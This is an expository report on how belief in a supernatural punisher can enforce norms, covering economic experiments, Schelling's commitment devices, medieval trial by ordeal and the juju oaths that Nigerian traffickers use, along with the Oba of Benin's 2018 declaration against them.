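# Commitment devices and the enforcement of norms by belief in a punisher

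## How belief in a punisher can hold up a norm

A norm is a rule that members of a group expect each other to follow, such as sharing the catch, repaying a loan or telling the truth in court. Some people follow norms because they agree with them, and others because they fear punishment. Often they fear punishment by someone other than the victim, such as a bystander, a judge, an ancestor or a god, which social scientists call third-party punishment. A perceived punisher is an agent that people believe punishes wrongdoing, whether or not it exists.

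The idea that society depends on belief in a punisher is old. The English philosopher John Locke held that states should not tolerate atheists, because promises and oaths could not bind them. Economists and evolutionary biologists have since broken Locke's claim into smaller ones they can test. They start by asking why cooperation should need a punisher.

### Why free-riding pays and punishing does not

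A simple experiment, the public goods game, shows the problem. Four players get 10 coins each, and each decides privately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each player ends with 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three players contribute everything and the fourth, Anna, contributes nothing, the pot grows from 30 to 60 and everyone receives 15. Anna still has her own 10, so she ends with 25.

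Anna does better by keeping her coins whatever the others do, because she gets back only half a coin for each one she puts in. The same holds for any group of *n* players and any multiplier *m* between 1 and *n*, because a contributed coin returns *m* coins to the group, which is more than 1, but only *m/n* to the contributor, which is less than 1. A player who takes the benefit and leaves the cost to others is called a free-rider.

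Punishment can make contributing the better choice if players can see who gave what and can spend coins to destroy other players' coins, with each coin spent destroying three. If a contributor spends 2 coins on Anna, she drops from 25 to 19, which is less than the 20 she would have had by contributing. A player who expects this will contribute. But the punisher now has 13 coins, while the two contributors who did nothing have 15, and if Anna behaves better in the next round, they gain as much as the punisher does. Each contributor would therefore rather leave the punishing to another, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem, and if all of them wait, nobody punishes Anna.

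Johnson and Krüger (2004), in *The Good of Wrath*, find the usual solutions to this problem unsatisfactory. A state can do the punishing, but early human societies had no state. Theorists can assume that punishers lose nothing by punishing, but any loss brings the problem back. People might also punish those who fail to punish, but then others must punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end, which hardly describes real life. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter suggested that cheats make people angry enough to pay for revenge. Johnson and Krüger object that the subjects in Fehr and Gächter's experiments punished anonymously by pressing a button, whereas a villager who punishes a neighbour has to face the neighbour afterwards.

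### What a bystander will pay

Some people punish at their own expense, even when the wrong didn't affect them. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, measured how many people do this and how severely they punish. They began with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and another has to accept the division. Player A had 100 points and could give up to 50, in steps of 10, to player B, who had none. The experimenters then added a bystander, player C, who had 50 points and could spend them to punish A. A lost three points for each one C spent. A's choice could not affect C's income, the 66 students in Zurich played only once, and none learned who the others were, so a selfish C would never have spent anything. The experimenters used the term "deduction points" in the instructions and avoided the word "punish". C had to choose a deduction for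 each possible transfer before learning which one A had made.

At every transfer below an equal split, roughly 60% of the bystanders paid to punish. When the dictator gave nothing, bystanders spent 14 points on average, which cost the dictator 42. Each 10 points held back cost the dictator 8.4 on average, so keeping points was still slightly profitable. Recipients expected a slightly larger penalty of 9.9 points for each 10 held back, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dictators gave away 24.5 points on average, not much more than the 20% or so that is usual in games with no punisher. That comparison is across different studies, but it suggests that the prospect of a fine from a real bystander did not increase giving by much.

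Fehr and Fischbacher found much the same with a cooperation norm. Two players could each keep 10 points or hand them over, in which case the other received 30. Eleven of 24 bystanders punished a player who kept the points while the partner handed them over, but only five did so when both players kept theirs. In a further experiment, victims spent an average of 8.4 points punishing a player who kept the points, enough to turn a gain of 10 into a clear loss. Bystanders spent only 3.1 when the partner had cooperated, and the cheat still finished ahead, with about 31 points against 28 for a cooperator.

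Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that it takes more than one bystander to enforce the norm, and they think real life usually provides several. They may be right, but their experiment gave each wrongdoer only one potential punisher. When there are several, each can wait for someone else to act, so the second-order problem returns.

### Commitment devices

A person can arrange beforehand that a breach will be punished, so punishment need not depend on what other people feel like doing afterwards. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic analysis of such arrangements. He writes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory instead of the book itself.

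Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says he will go no higher. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see this. The buyer has gained by what Schelling calls a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". But the seller can undo this advantage by finding the third person and paying him a modest sum to cancel the bet.

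Schelling also considered a penalty that exists only in belief. Suppose part of the population belongs to a cult in which the words "cross my heart" are, or are believed to be, absolutely binding, and everyone knows who belongs. A member who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has made a final offer, while everyone knows that a non-member who names a price is only bargaining. The belief gives members this power only because the other side knows they hold it.

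Later economists have mostly used the term for arrangements aimed at one's own behavior. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device as an arrangement by which people penalize or rule out some of their own future choices in order to stick to a plan. This definition excludes arrangements meant to influence others, such as that of Schelling's house buyer. Norms involve both uses, so this report defines a commitment device more widely, as an arrangement made now that increases the penalty for a later breach or makes the breach harder or less tempting.

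Commitment devices can change a person's payoffs, options or motives. A retirement account with a penalty for early withdrawal changes payoffs, though the saver can still take the money out. A time lock on a bank vault removes an option, as did the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast while the Sirens sang. Other devices work on motives. In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, Fessler and Quintelier give the example of an alcoholic who was demoted for drinking and posts the demotion letter on his liquor cabinet. The letter imposes no penalty if he drinks, but it brings back the shame that made him want to stop. Fessler and Quintelier call commitment objective when external disincentives or closed-off options hold the choice in place, and subjective when emotions and values do.

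A god's punishment does not fit neatly into this scheme. The believer sees it as an external penalty, much like a fine, while an observer who does not share the belief sees it as existing only in the believer's mind. The believer therefore responds as if payoffs had changed, but the penalty disappears as soon as the belief does, without anyone repealing it. A belief that someone grew up with is also not a commitment device in itself, since nobody arranged it for a purpose. It becomes part of one when the person swears an oath that places a particular promise under the god's threat.

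### How much belief it takes

Suppose a person gains 10 by cheating, and other people catch a cheat one time in ten and impose a fine of 50. The expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which leaves an expected net gain of 5. To make cheating look like a losing choice, belief in a punisher has to add more than 5 to the loss the person expects.

Now add a god who always sees and who inflicts a harm of 50. Write *c* for the person's credence in this god, that is, the probability from 0 to 1 that the person gives to the god's existing and acting in this way. The expected loss becomes 5 + 50*c*, and cheating stops paying once this exceeds 10, which happens when *c* is above 0.1. In general, if cheating gains *G*, people catch cheats with probability *p* and fine them *F*, and the god inflicts *H*, then cheating stops paying when

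*c* > (*G* − *pF*) / *H*.

So a person who thinks the god probably does not exist may still have reason to behave. The threshold moves a good deal with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Expected loss from human punishment | Credence above which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 | 0.1 |
| Nobody can catch the cheat | 0 | 0.2 |
| The god inflicts 500 instead of 50 | 5 | 0.01 |
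| The god inflicts 50, but so far off that it weighs like 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| People catch one cheat in four | 12.5 | none needed |

A very large threat can hold up a norm even when people barely believe in the punisher. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal's wager uses the same logic, since any chance above zero is enough if the stakes are infinite. Belief must be stronger if the punishment is distant or the god forgives easily. Better policing can make belief in the god unnecessary.

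Because of the threshold, a belief can also weaken for a long time without any visible effect. In the first case, a person whose credence falls from 0.6 to 0.15 behaves as before, but a further fall to 0.08 makes cheating worthwhile. In a population with many different credences, the change would look gradual because people would cross the threshold at different times.

The calculation assumes that believers weigh the odds, which real believers may not do. Someone who professes complete faith in church may not be thinking of God when they have a chance to steal from an open till. The relevant credence is the one that influences a person at the moment of temptation, which is why some experimenters have reminded people of God just before a game for money.

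### A punisher whom nobody has to pay

The political scientist Johnson and the zoologist Krüger argue that belief in such a god solves the problem that human punishers cannot. Cheats suffer automatically. There are no second-order free-riders, because "God does everything", and nobody has to risk reprisals by acting as a vigilante. The god also sees every offence, even in thought, so the deterrent can work before the act. The god need not exist for this to work, because fear of punishment is enough to deter people.

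In this argument, belief in a god who punishes spares people the burden of carrying out each punishment, but they still have to teach the belief and keep up the rites that make it vivid. Johnson and Krüger themselves add that communities back up the god's threat by shaming and casting out those who disregard the norms. These are human punishments, with the usual burdens for the people who carry them out.

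A harder objection is that fear of a spirit can remove the need for human punishers but still leave free-riders who lack the fear with an advantage. Bourrat and Viciana (2016), in *Supernatural Beliefs and the Evolution of Cooperation*, imagine a population in which everyone cooperates out of this fear. One individual, born without it, benefits from the others' cooperation without contributing and leaves more descendants, until the fearless have taken over. Punishment in an afterlife does not help, because natural selection cannot act on a loss that comes after death.

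Johnson and Krüger gave several replies to a version of this objection. Believers earn a good reputation and receive more help in return. Unbelief is rare in a small society with no rival explanation of thunder or disease. Pascal's wager would also have been persuasive there, and it is usually easier to accept what everyone else says. The point about reputation is the most useful of these, because a bad reputation harms the unbeliever in this life.

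In 2011, the biologist Jeffrey Schloss and the philosopher Michael Murray pointed out that writers on supernatural punishment had been treating two explanations of the belief's spread as one. The first is that the belief raised cooperation. The second is that people who feared a god cheated less, and so were punished less by other people. Bourrat and Viciana single out Schloss and Murray as a notable exception in a literature that seldom distinguishes the mechanisms.

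Suppose again that a person gains 10 by cheating. The real loss from being found out, including lost reputation, averages 15, but he guesses it is 5. Fear of a god keeps him honest and leaves him 5 better off each time. If the real loss is only 5, as in the earlier example, the same fear leaves him 5 worse off each time. Avoiding punishment can therefore explain the belief only where human punishment was already severe and people tended to underestimate it. Even there, as Schloss and Murray note, a clever cheat might do better still by learning not to get caught.

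If the benefit of belief is cooperation itself, human punishment need not be severe, but something has to counter the advantage of not believing. Four believers in the public goods game take home 20 each instead of 10, yet an unbeliever among three believers takes home 25. The belief can last if groups of believers outcompete other groups, or if believers can recognise one another and exclude everyone else, and Johnson and Krüger allow for both possibilities.

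In *Supernatural punishment and individual social compliance across cultures*, Bourrat, Atkinson and Dunbar (2011) used a standard database of 186 societies to test the theory's prediction that fear of spirits, witches, sorcerers and the evil eye goes with better individual conduct, such as compliance with norms or less theft and assault. The results did not fit the prediction. The measures are crude, since people who blame illness on angry spirits may not think those spirits care about theft. Still, the finding counts against the idea that fear of any supernatural agent is enough to uphold a norm.

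### Three accounts of what the belief does

Johnson and Krüger's view is the best-known form of the deterrence account, in which belief in punishing gods sustains cooperation because people fear the punishment. If the belief fades, cooperation should fall unless something else starts catching and punishing cheats. They suggest that courts, police and public scrutiny may have taken over this role in countries where religion has declined, so people there have less need of the god.

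The anthropologists William Irons and Richard Sosis developed the signalling account, on which religion sustains cooperation because demanding practices show who is committed. Fasts, dress codes and long rituals put off people who would join only for the benefits, so those who remain can trust each other. On this account, fear of punishment matters less than the demands of membership. A group that lost its fear of hell should therefore go on cooperating if it kept its demanding practices, but a group that dropped those practices should start to have trouble with free-riders even if it still believed in hell.

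In *Supernatural punishment beliefs as cognitively compelling tools of social control*, Fitouchi and Singh (2022) propose a social-control account, in which people endorse punishing gods to get others to cooperate. Others accept the idea because it comes easily to mind: it seems to explain misfortune, fits the intuition that wrongdoers get what they deserve, carries a warning, and makes those who profess it look trustworthy. The belief could spread this way without making anyone behave better. If it faded, cooperation might not change, and it might have faded because people who already trusted their neighbours or their courts stopped finding the threat worth repeating.

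## Trial by ordeal in medieval Europe

Fear of God may deter wrongdoing, but it can also help a court find out who did wrong. Between the ninth and thirteenth centuries, European courts settled some of their hardest cases by ordeal, a physical test whose result people took as God's verdict. In the hot-water ordeal, the accused reached into a boiling cauldron for a ring or a stone. In the hot-iron ordeal, he carried a piece of glowing iron, usually for nine paces. A priest then bandaged and sealed the hand. He opened the bandage three days later, and a clean hand meant innocence. In the cold-water ordeal, the priest had the accused tied up and lowered into a pool. People believed that holy water rejected the guilty, so they took floating as proof of guilt and sinking as proof of innocence.

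The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Ordeals* (2012) that trials by ordeal usually reached the right verdict. In his account, God did not intervene, but the accused believed that God might, and this belief led guilty and innocent people to make different choices.

### Which cases went to ordeal, and who ran it

Courts used ordeals mostly for crimes such as killing, robbery and arson, and only when they had no confession or reliable witness. Twelfth-century English law allowed the hot iron only "where the naked truth cannot otherwise be explored". In many doubtful cases the accused could clear himself with an oath, sometimes with a set number of oath-helpers who swore in his support. But courts did not accept oaths from unfree people, foreigners or known perjurers, and some of the accused could not find enough helpers.

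Judges ordered ordeals and clergy ran them. The fullest record comes from Varad in the Kingdom of Hungary (now Oradea, Romania), where the cathedral clergy kept a register between 1208 and 1235. A bishop had the register printed in 1550, and the manuscript has since disappeared, as Lysý, Múcska and Rošková (2024) recount in their edition of the text, *Regestrum Varadinense seu Ritus explorandae veritatis*.

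*The Trial by Hot Iron Ceremony* (Makó Lupescu, 1999) reconstructs the procedure at Varad. The accused fasted for three days, while the clergy probably sealed his hand to stop him treating it with drugs. In the cathedral, the bishop blessed the iron, the fireplace and the fire. The accused swore that he was innocent and had not prepared his hand, then picked up the hot iron and walked with it. Three days later the canons, the clergy attached to the cathedral, opened the bandage. If the wound was healing without pus or discoloration, they cleared him. A lay judge sentenced those who failed, and Makó Lupescu found cases of hanging, mutilation and sale into servitude.

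### Why a guilty believer would refuse

Suppose a farmer accuses his neighbour of stealing an ox. There are no witnesses, and the court orders the neighbour to carry a hot iron. He can undergo the ordeal or avoid it by confessing or settling with the farmer. Suppose failing the ordeal would do him 100 units of harm, counting both the burn and the punishment, and confessing or settling would do him 40.

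Suppose the accused neighbour is certain that God will reveal the truth. If he is guilty, he expects to lose 100 by carrying the iron, so he settles for 40. If he is innocent, he expects to lose nothing, so he agrees to carry it. The priest sees him agree, concludes he is innocent and makes sure the iron does not burn him. The neighbour's hand is unhurt, as he expected, and his faith in the ordeal grows.

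Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which the guilty and the innocent choose differently and neither group expects to gain by copying the other. It works like a costly signal, except that the extra harm to the guilty exists only in their expectations.

Priests had plenty of chances to arrange the result. Under a tenth-century English rule, only the priest and the accused could stay in the church after the fire was brought in, until witnesses entered to check the iron. Nobody could tend the fire after the service began, so the iron lay on dying coals until the last prayer, which the priest could draw out. The spectators stood along the walls, and the accused had his hand sprinkled with holy water before he picked up the iron. Inspecting the burn after the bandage came off also required judgment. Ho (2003), in *The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof*, cites the historian D. W. Rollason's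 point that almost any burn would fester a little without disinfectants, so someone had to decide how much festering indicated guilt.

### What doubt does to the sorting

Few people can have been certain. Let *b* be the accused's credence that God will decide the ordeal, and suppose that if God does not, the ordeal convicts 20% of people whether or not they are guilty. A guilty person then expects to lose

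100(*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)) = 20 + 80*b*,

which is more than the 40 for settling once *b* is above 0.25. An innocent person expects to lose only 20(1 − *b*), which is never more than 20, and so always accepts. At a credence of 0.5, for example, the guilty person expects to lose 60 and the innocent person 10. The difference between them is always 100*b*, so with no belief at all they face the same odds and make the same choice.

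The ordeal separates the guilty from the innocent less well as more of the guilty fall below 0.25. If 200 people are accused, half of them guilty, and a quarter of the guilty are below the threshold, then all 100 innocent people and 25 guilty ones accept the ordeal. One volunteer in five is guilty, and a priest who acquits most volunteers will free most of the guilty ones too. If everyone falls below 0.25, all 200 accept and the priest learns nothing from their willingness.

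He can respond by convicting more of the people who accept. That frightens off guilty doubters, but if he goes too far it frightens off innocent ones as well. With the same costs, the limits are:

| Credence in God's judgment | Conviction rate needed to deter the guilty | Rate at which the innocent also refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 80% |
| 0.25 | just over 20% | 53% |
| 0.1 | just over 33% | 44% |
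| 0.05 | just over 37% | 42% |
| 0 | no rate separates them | 40% |

At a credence of 0.1, the priest has to convict a third of the volunteers even though all of them are innocent. Leeson points out that this is unjust and also endangers the system. One medieval court hanged a man who had failed an ordeal for murder, and a few weeks later his supposed victim came home. If such mistakes were often discovered, belief would fall, priests would have to convict more innocent people, and more mistakes would come to light. Leeson thinks such discoveries were rare because courts used ordeals in cases where new evidence was unlikely to turn up.

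The economist Harald Wiese, in a paper also titled *Ordeals*, objects to one step in Leeson's model. Defendants in the model treat the past conviction rate as their own chance of conviction if God does not intervene, but God may have decided some of those past verdicts. Someone who thinks that God decides half of all ordeals, and that only innocent people undergo them, would expect an overall acquittal rate of 80% if priests acquitted 60% in the other half. The correction matters if people thought God decided some ordeals and left others to the priest. If they were unsure whether God decided any, Leeson's step is sound, because without God, priests would have decided all the past verdicts.

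### The acquittals at Varad and in England

If only innocent people accepted the ordeal and priests protected them, most people who went through it should have passed. Leeson reports 308 cases from the Varad register, of which 100 ended without a verdict because the parties settled (75) or the accuser withdrew (25). The accused passed in 130 of the other 208 cases, or 62.5%. Makó Lupescu counted people instead of cases and found 222 cleared and 101 guilty, so about 69% of those with a verdict passed. English royal court rolls from 1194 to 1219 give the outcome for only 19 people, of whom 17 passed, including all three who carried hot iron.

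It is hard to explain why so many hands were healthy after the ordeal unless the clergy cooled the iron or judged the wounds leniently. English judges also seem to have chosen ordeals that people could pass. Of 84 men in the rolls between 1194 and 1208, they sent at least 79 to cold water, but they sent all seven women to hot iron. Margaret Kerr and colleagues, whose counts Leeson uses, estimate that a lean man has an 80% chance of sinking, and so passing, while a lean woman has only a 40% chance.

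These figures are good evidence that the courts were lenient, but weak evidence about the accuracy of their verdicts, since nobody now knows which of the accused were guilty. Kerr and colleagues think the courts were merciful. Merciful courts could have left the same record even if they learned nothing from people's willingness to undergo the ordeal. In the cold water ordeal, a man could pass because he was thin, without any help from the priest.

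The failures are harder for Leeson to explain. If the sorting worked perfectly, everyone who carried the iron at Varad was innocent, so the clergy condemned innocent people in 78 cases. With the costs used above, the clergy would need a conviction rate as high as 37.5% only if credence had fallen to about 0.04. Yet Makó Lupescu concludes that people at Varad had extraordinary faith in the ordeal.

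The real losses may have been very different. Some people at Varad settled for between one and four marks of silver, while those who failed the ordeal could be hanged or sold along with their families. Suppose settling meant a loss of 10 instead of 40. At a conviction rate of 37.5%, a guilty person with no belief in God would expect to lose 37.5 and would settle anyway. An innocent person would need a credence above 0.73 to accept the ordeal. Belief would then matter more for persuading the innocent to go through with it than for deterring the guilty.

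Some of the accused could not avoid the ordeal without severe punishment. A settlement needed the accuser's agreement, and judges could condemn people who failed to appear. In 1216 a man named Szegő confessed to helping in an abduction, and the court had him blinded. When the punishment for confessing is as severe as the punishment for failing, even a guilty person who strongly believes in God's judgment may as well try the ordeal. This could account for some of the failures, but it also means that willingness to carry the iron was weaker evidence of innocence than it is in Leeson's model.

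The accused did not always carry the iron. Makó Lupescu found 32 cases in which someone carried it for another person, including a father who was burned while carrying it for his daughter, and 21 in which one person carried it for a group. Leeson replies that a guilty party would still expect a substitute to fail, which holds if the party knows the truth. But Lysý and colleagues point out that some of the Varad disputes were about a group's legal status and duties, in which both sides could honestly think they were right.

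### Guilty volunteers and tactical offers

In *Just one long ordeal?* (History News Network, 2010), the medievalist Jonathan Jarrett answers Leeson with a case from Catalonia. In 988 the monastery of Sant Cugat accused Sentemir of getting his wife to burn his brother's will, which left the monks a generous bequest. A priest testified that he had seen the will. Sentemir denied everything and offered to undergo the ordeal of boiling water, trusting, according to the record, in curses and incantations he knew. The water burned his hand, and he confessed.

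Sentemir may well have believed in God's judgment, but he also thought he could beat it. The model should therefore use a person's credence both that God will decide the case and that no trick can change the result. To guard against tricks, the clergy at Varad used seals and made people swear that they had not treated their hands. In four cases they found a seal broken or forged, and Makó Lupescu reports that they judged the accused guilty each time.

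The case is imperfect evidence against Leeson, though. The abbot of Sant Cugat helped preside over the court, and his monastery stood to gain if Sentemir failed. The court already had a witness against Sentemir, so it had little reason to take his offer as a sign of innocence.

Jarrett also draws on the historian Stephen White's study of lawsuits in western France between 1050 and 1110. People there proposed ordeals more often than they carried them out, and the side that backed out was often the one that had proposed the ordeal. An offer to undergo an ordeal could delay a case or push the other side towards a compromise. Litigants knew that ordeals could be rigged, and they preferred friendly judges. Leeson's theory predicts that guilty people will back out, but an innocent person facing a hostile court also had reason to.

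In Jarrett's view, medieval courts wanted peace more than a correct verdict. Lysý and colleagues say much the same about Varad, where the accuser could drop the charge at any time until the clergy opened the bandage. In 1219, a man named Vnuca withdrew an accusation of theft just as the accused, Paul, held out his hand for inspection.

Jarrett finds it implausible that nearly everyone was devout while the priests were all cynics. Leeson answers that priests could believe God was guiding them as they adjusted the fire. Wiese adds that the mathematics stays the same if *b* is the accused's credence that the *priest* will somehow reach the right verdict. A guilty villager who thought the priest was a shrewd judge of character would have had the same reason to settle. This makes the theory easier to believe, but it also reduces the role of belief in God.

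### Unbelievers, and accusers who share the risk

An ordeal cannot separate the guilty from the innocent among people who do not believe in it, so Leeson predicts that courts would not use ordeals on known unbelievers. Charlemagne's laws from the early ninth century fit this prediction. A Christian accused by a Jew could clear himself with witnesses and an oath or by carrying hot iron, but a Jew accused by a Christian needed only witnesses and an oath. The historian Robert Bartlett gives a simpler explanation, that Christians saw no sense in applying the ordeal to non-Christians because it involved mass and communion. The laws fit both explanations, so they are not evidence for one over the other.

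Wiese found similar rules in old Indian law texts. These describe ordeals in which the accused carried a hot iron ball, or stayed under water until a runner brought back an arrow. They generally reserve ordeals for serious and doubtful cases, and one bars atheists from all of them. Wiese finds this telling, since a god could judge an atheist as easily as a believer. But another text bars women, drinkers and gamblers, as well as atheists, from the holy-water ordeal, in which the accused drank sacred water and waited to see if misfortune followed. Its writers may therefore have been excluding people they thought unworthy. The texts don't record how many people passed.

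Many of them add a condition missing from Leeson's model: the accuser had to agree to the ordeal and accept a punishment if the accused passed. Suppose that both sides have a credence of 0.5 in God's judgment and that the ordeal otherwise convicts 20%, as before. An innocent person then passes with a probability of 0.9, so a false accuser should go ahead only if winning is worth more than nine times the punishment he risks. A guilty person passes with a probability of 0.4, so an honest accuser should go ahead if winning is worth more than two-thirds of the punishment. Belief in God's judgment therefore discourages lying accusers as well as guilty defendants. Wiese expects that one side or the other would usually give way, so few ordeals would take place.

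Accusers at Varad could also face this kind of risk. In 1235 a man named Hagya accused one Henguch of theft. When Henguch passed the ordeal, the judge fined Hagya six marks. Hagya could not pay, so the judge handed him over as a pledge for the debt, with his wife and only son. Makó Lupescu cites the case as an example of a court condemning an accuser for a false charge. The prospect of such a penalty may be one reason accusers like Vnuca withdrew.

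### The ban of 1215

Some churchmen had always doubted that ordeals were properly Christian, and in the twelfth century their criticism gained ground. They argued that the Bible did not support trials by hot iron or water, and that a priest who asked God for a miracle on demand was putting God to the test, which the Bible forbids. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a meeting of bishops under Pope Innocent III, forbade clergy to bless ordeals of hot water, cold water or hot iron. The ban is part of a longer rule against clergy taking part in bloodshed, as Baldwin (1961) notes in *The Intellectual Preparation for the Canon of 1215 against Ordeals*.

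Denmark abolished ordeals in 1216, England in 1219 and Scotland in 1230. They lasted longer where priests ignored the ban, as at Varad, where the last hot-iron case in the register dates from 1234. Leeson contrasts ordeals with trial by combat, in which the two sides or their champions fought. The council condemned combat too, but it did not require a priest, and courts in several countries kept using it for centuries.

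Leeson concludes that ordeals collapsed because the church withdrew the religious authority behind people's belief in them. Secular officials did think the priest's blessing mattered, since before 1215 some of them fined priests who refused to give it. But the church's ban in 1215 also removed the priests who ran the test. If Leeson is right that these priests had been protecting the innocent, a lay court that continued without them would have started burning innocent people, however strongly everyone still believed in ordeals.

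Courts still had to decide doubtful cases. English courts turned to trial by jury, in which sworn local men decided whether the accused was guilty. Courts on the continent turned to inquisition, in which a judge investigated the case himself. Both methods relied on people to find out what the accused had done, instead of relying on the accused to give himself away.

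## Oaths and protective rituals in West and Central Africa

An oath can bind a believer for years, even on another continent, whereas an ordeal needed the accused's belief for only a few days. Traffickers in Nigeria have used oaths to collect debts from women they send to Europe. Before she leaves, a woman swears before a priest that she will repay the cost of her journey and never betray the people who paid for it. Most of the women come from Edo State in the south, where many Christians and Muslims also fear the older gods. The rituals of those gods are still called juju, a name European colonisers gave them.

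### A debt without a guard

In TIME's *An Ancient Curse Kept Nigerian Women Bound to Sex Slavery*, a science graduate who goes by the name Wealth describes the oath she swore in 2012, when she thought she was going to Italy to sell African food. A priest took her underwear, some of her blood, and clippings of her nails and hair, tied them into a bundle and kept it at his shrine. The oath would hold for as long as the bundle stayed there. She believed the curse would kill her and her family if she broke the oath. Dunkerley (2018), in *Exploring the use of juju in Nigerian human trafficking networks*, adds that the promises not to escape and not to tell the authorities matter to traffickers as much as the money does.

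Wealth swore her oath before she knew how much she would owe. In Turin her employer, known as a madam, told her that she owed 65,000 euros and would have to pay it off through prostitution. Another woman, Faith, agreed to a debt of 56,000 before she left for Moscow. Her madam had not told her that the debt was in dollars. The same figure in Nigerian currency would have been worth about $350. Both women accepted the penalty before their madams told them the real size of the debt, whereas the house buyer in Schelling's example chose his own penalty and knew what price it protected.

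The oath helps traffickers collect a debt that no court will enforce. By TIME's figures, they spend about $2,000 on moving a woman to Italy through Libya, plus $1,000 for the priest, and then collect between $35,000 and $80,000 from her. She could escape the debt by going to the police. A guard could stop her, but the madam would have to pay him for years. A woman who fears the curse keeps paying without being watched, and she also refuses to testify, which protects the traffickers from prosecution. In the 15 years to 2018, Nigeria's anti-trafficking agency, NAPTIP, made several thousand arrests but secured only 338 convictions, largely because victims rarely came forward.

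The threat is so severe that it can work even on a woman who doubts it. If she thinks her own death and her family's would be a hundred times worse than staying and paying, she will stay as long as she believes there is more than a 1 in 100 chance that the curse is real.

Events can also seem to confirm the curse, because someone who expects death, madness or any unexplained illness will sooner or later find something that fits. Nwaubani (2018), in *Black magic ban dents sex trafficking in Nigeria*, interviewed Florence, whom traffickers took to Russia at 18. She paid her madam at least $45,000 over five years and then refused to pay more. A week later, sores appeared on her face. Several hospitals could not explain them, and she blamed juju.

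It is hard to tell how much of the women's obedience came from the oath alone. Wealth's madam also locked her in a bedroom. Wealth's later behaviour is better evidence of the oath's effect. The Italian police deported her, and a few months later the madam traced her in Nigeria. Although Wealth was at home and out of reach, she boarded another flight to Europe in January 2014 because she feared the curse. She got only as far as Istanbul, where officials found her papers suspicious and sent her back. CSEM's *Cursed or Blessed* describes a woman called Precious who often ran away from the centre that sheltered her, climbing out of the window on knotted sheets.

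The professionals Dunkerley interviewed in Britain listed other means of control alongside the oath, including rape, physical threats, threats of deportation and the belief that the police were corrupt. Some women may also feel they owe the money. According to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), victims in Edo often know their traffickers and see them as sponsors who helped them travel.

### The Oba's declaration

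Nigerian law had done little to stop the oaths, so Julie Okah-Donli, the head of the anti-trafficking agency NAPTIP, turned to Oba Ewuare II, whom the priests feared. He is the traditional ruler of the Kingdom of Benin in Edo State (not the country of Benin) and had served as Nigeria's ambassador to Italy. On 9 March 2018 he summoned about 500 priests and practitioners to his palace and brought out a carving of a deity that had supposedly not seen sunlight for more than 800 years. He declared the victims' oaths void and cursed the people behind the trafficking. Ebegbulem (2018) reported the next day, in *"Our gods will destroy you"; Oba of Benin curse human traffickers*, that the curse covered both traffickers and the priests who administered the oaths. It also covered parents who took part, according to Mail & Guardian's *The Nigerian king who cursed the sex traffickers* (2019).

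The declaration was meant to free the women and frighten the traffickers, and frightening the traffickers was probably easier. If a woman stays whenever she thinks there is more than a 1 in 100 chance that the curse still binds her, she must be at least 99% sure that the Oba has freed her before she will leave. Even a small doubt about whether his declaration works in Italy could keep her from leaving. The same reasoning helps the Oba deter priests. A priest earns $1,000 for administering an oath, but if he thinks the Oba's curse might kill him, he has reason to stop even if he thinks it probably won't.

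The first reports fit this fairly well. David Ubebe, a priest who had administered oaths for eight years, told Nwaubani that he had stopped because he did not want to die. He had also stopped taking calls from madams in Europe who wanted him to make women pay. Patience, a hairdresser who had sent dozens of girls abroad over 16 years, gave the same reason for stopping. TIME found priests pleading with families to collect the bundles.

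Madams in Europe, who had more money at stake and lived further away, were harder to persuade. Some released their victims, but others said the Oba's powers did not reach Europe. Itohan Okundaye, who had spent five years paying off a 40,000-euro debt in Italy, told the Mail & Guardian that some madams said the Oba could not tell them to stop collecting because he had not paid for the journey. Dick Omobude, a priest, said he knew other priests in Edo who continued to administer oaths.

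The most direct evidence about women who had already sworn comes from Adeyinka, Lietaert and Derluyn (2023), in *The Role of Juju Rituals in Human Trafficking of Nigerians*. They interviewed young women and teenagers repeatedly and found that the declaration was important in helping some of them leave the networks. Interviews of this kind cannot show how many others stayed.

NAPTIP's commander in Edo, Nduka Nwenwene, told Nwaubani in 2018 that people who had hidden or refused to give evidence were now coming forward. Florence was one of those who faced their traffickers in court. In ENACT's *Nigeria is using tradition to fight sex trafficking* (2019), NAPTIP's spokesperson said that victims were leaving their madams in Europe and testifying, and that the agency hoped to recruit other traditional rulers. Neither official gave a count of witnesses, and NAPTIP had an interest in calling the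 declaration a success because it had asked for it.

Convictions have not risen much. The 338 convictions before the declaration average about 23 a year. The Mail & Guardian gives 26 for 2018, and AFP's *Duped or spun with juju*, written some years later, gives 32 for the previous year. These figures may not cover the same offences, and a conviction depends on police and judges as well as a willing witness. Still, if fear of the oath had been the main obstacle to prosecution, one would expect a larger rise. The oaths have not disappeared either. AFP was still reporting them, and the Nigerian newspaper Leadership has since described victims who keep silent because of their oaths.

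Some traffickers used force when people stopped fearing the curse. Within weeks of the declaration, NAPTIP's office in Benin City told TIME about beatings of women who refused to pay and threats against potential witnesses. According to TIME, few traffickers had needed such methods while the oaths worked. That may overstate the change, since Dunkerley's interviewees had described violence before 2018, but it makes sense that creditors would turn to violence when they could no longer rely on fear of a spirit.

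The Oba's curse also had to seem stronger than the curses it replaced. Roland Nwoha, who works with returned victims in Benin City, told TIME that people were waiting for something to happen to traffickers who defied the Oba. If nothing did within a year, he said, the traffickers would look stronger than the Oba. Patience thought she already had proof that the Oba's curse worked, because a madam she knew in Europe had tried to extort more money from a girl and then developed an illness nobody could diagnose.

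### Why arrivals in Italy don't settle the matter

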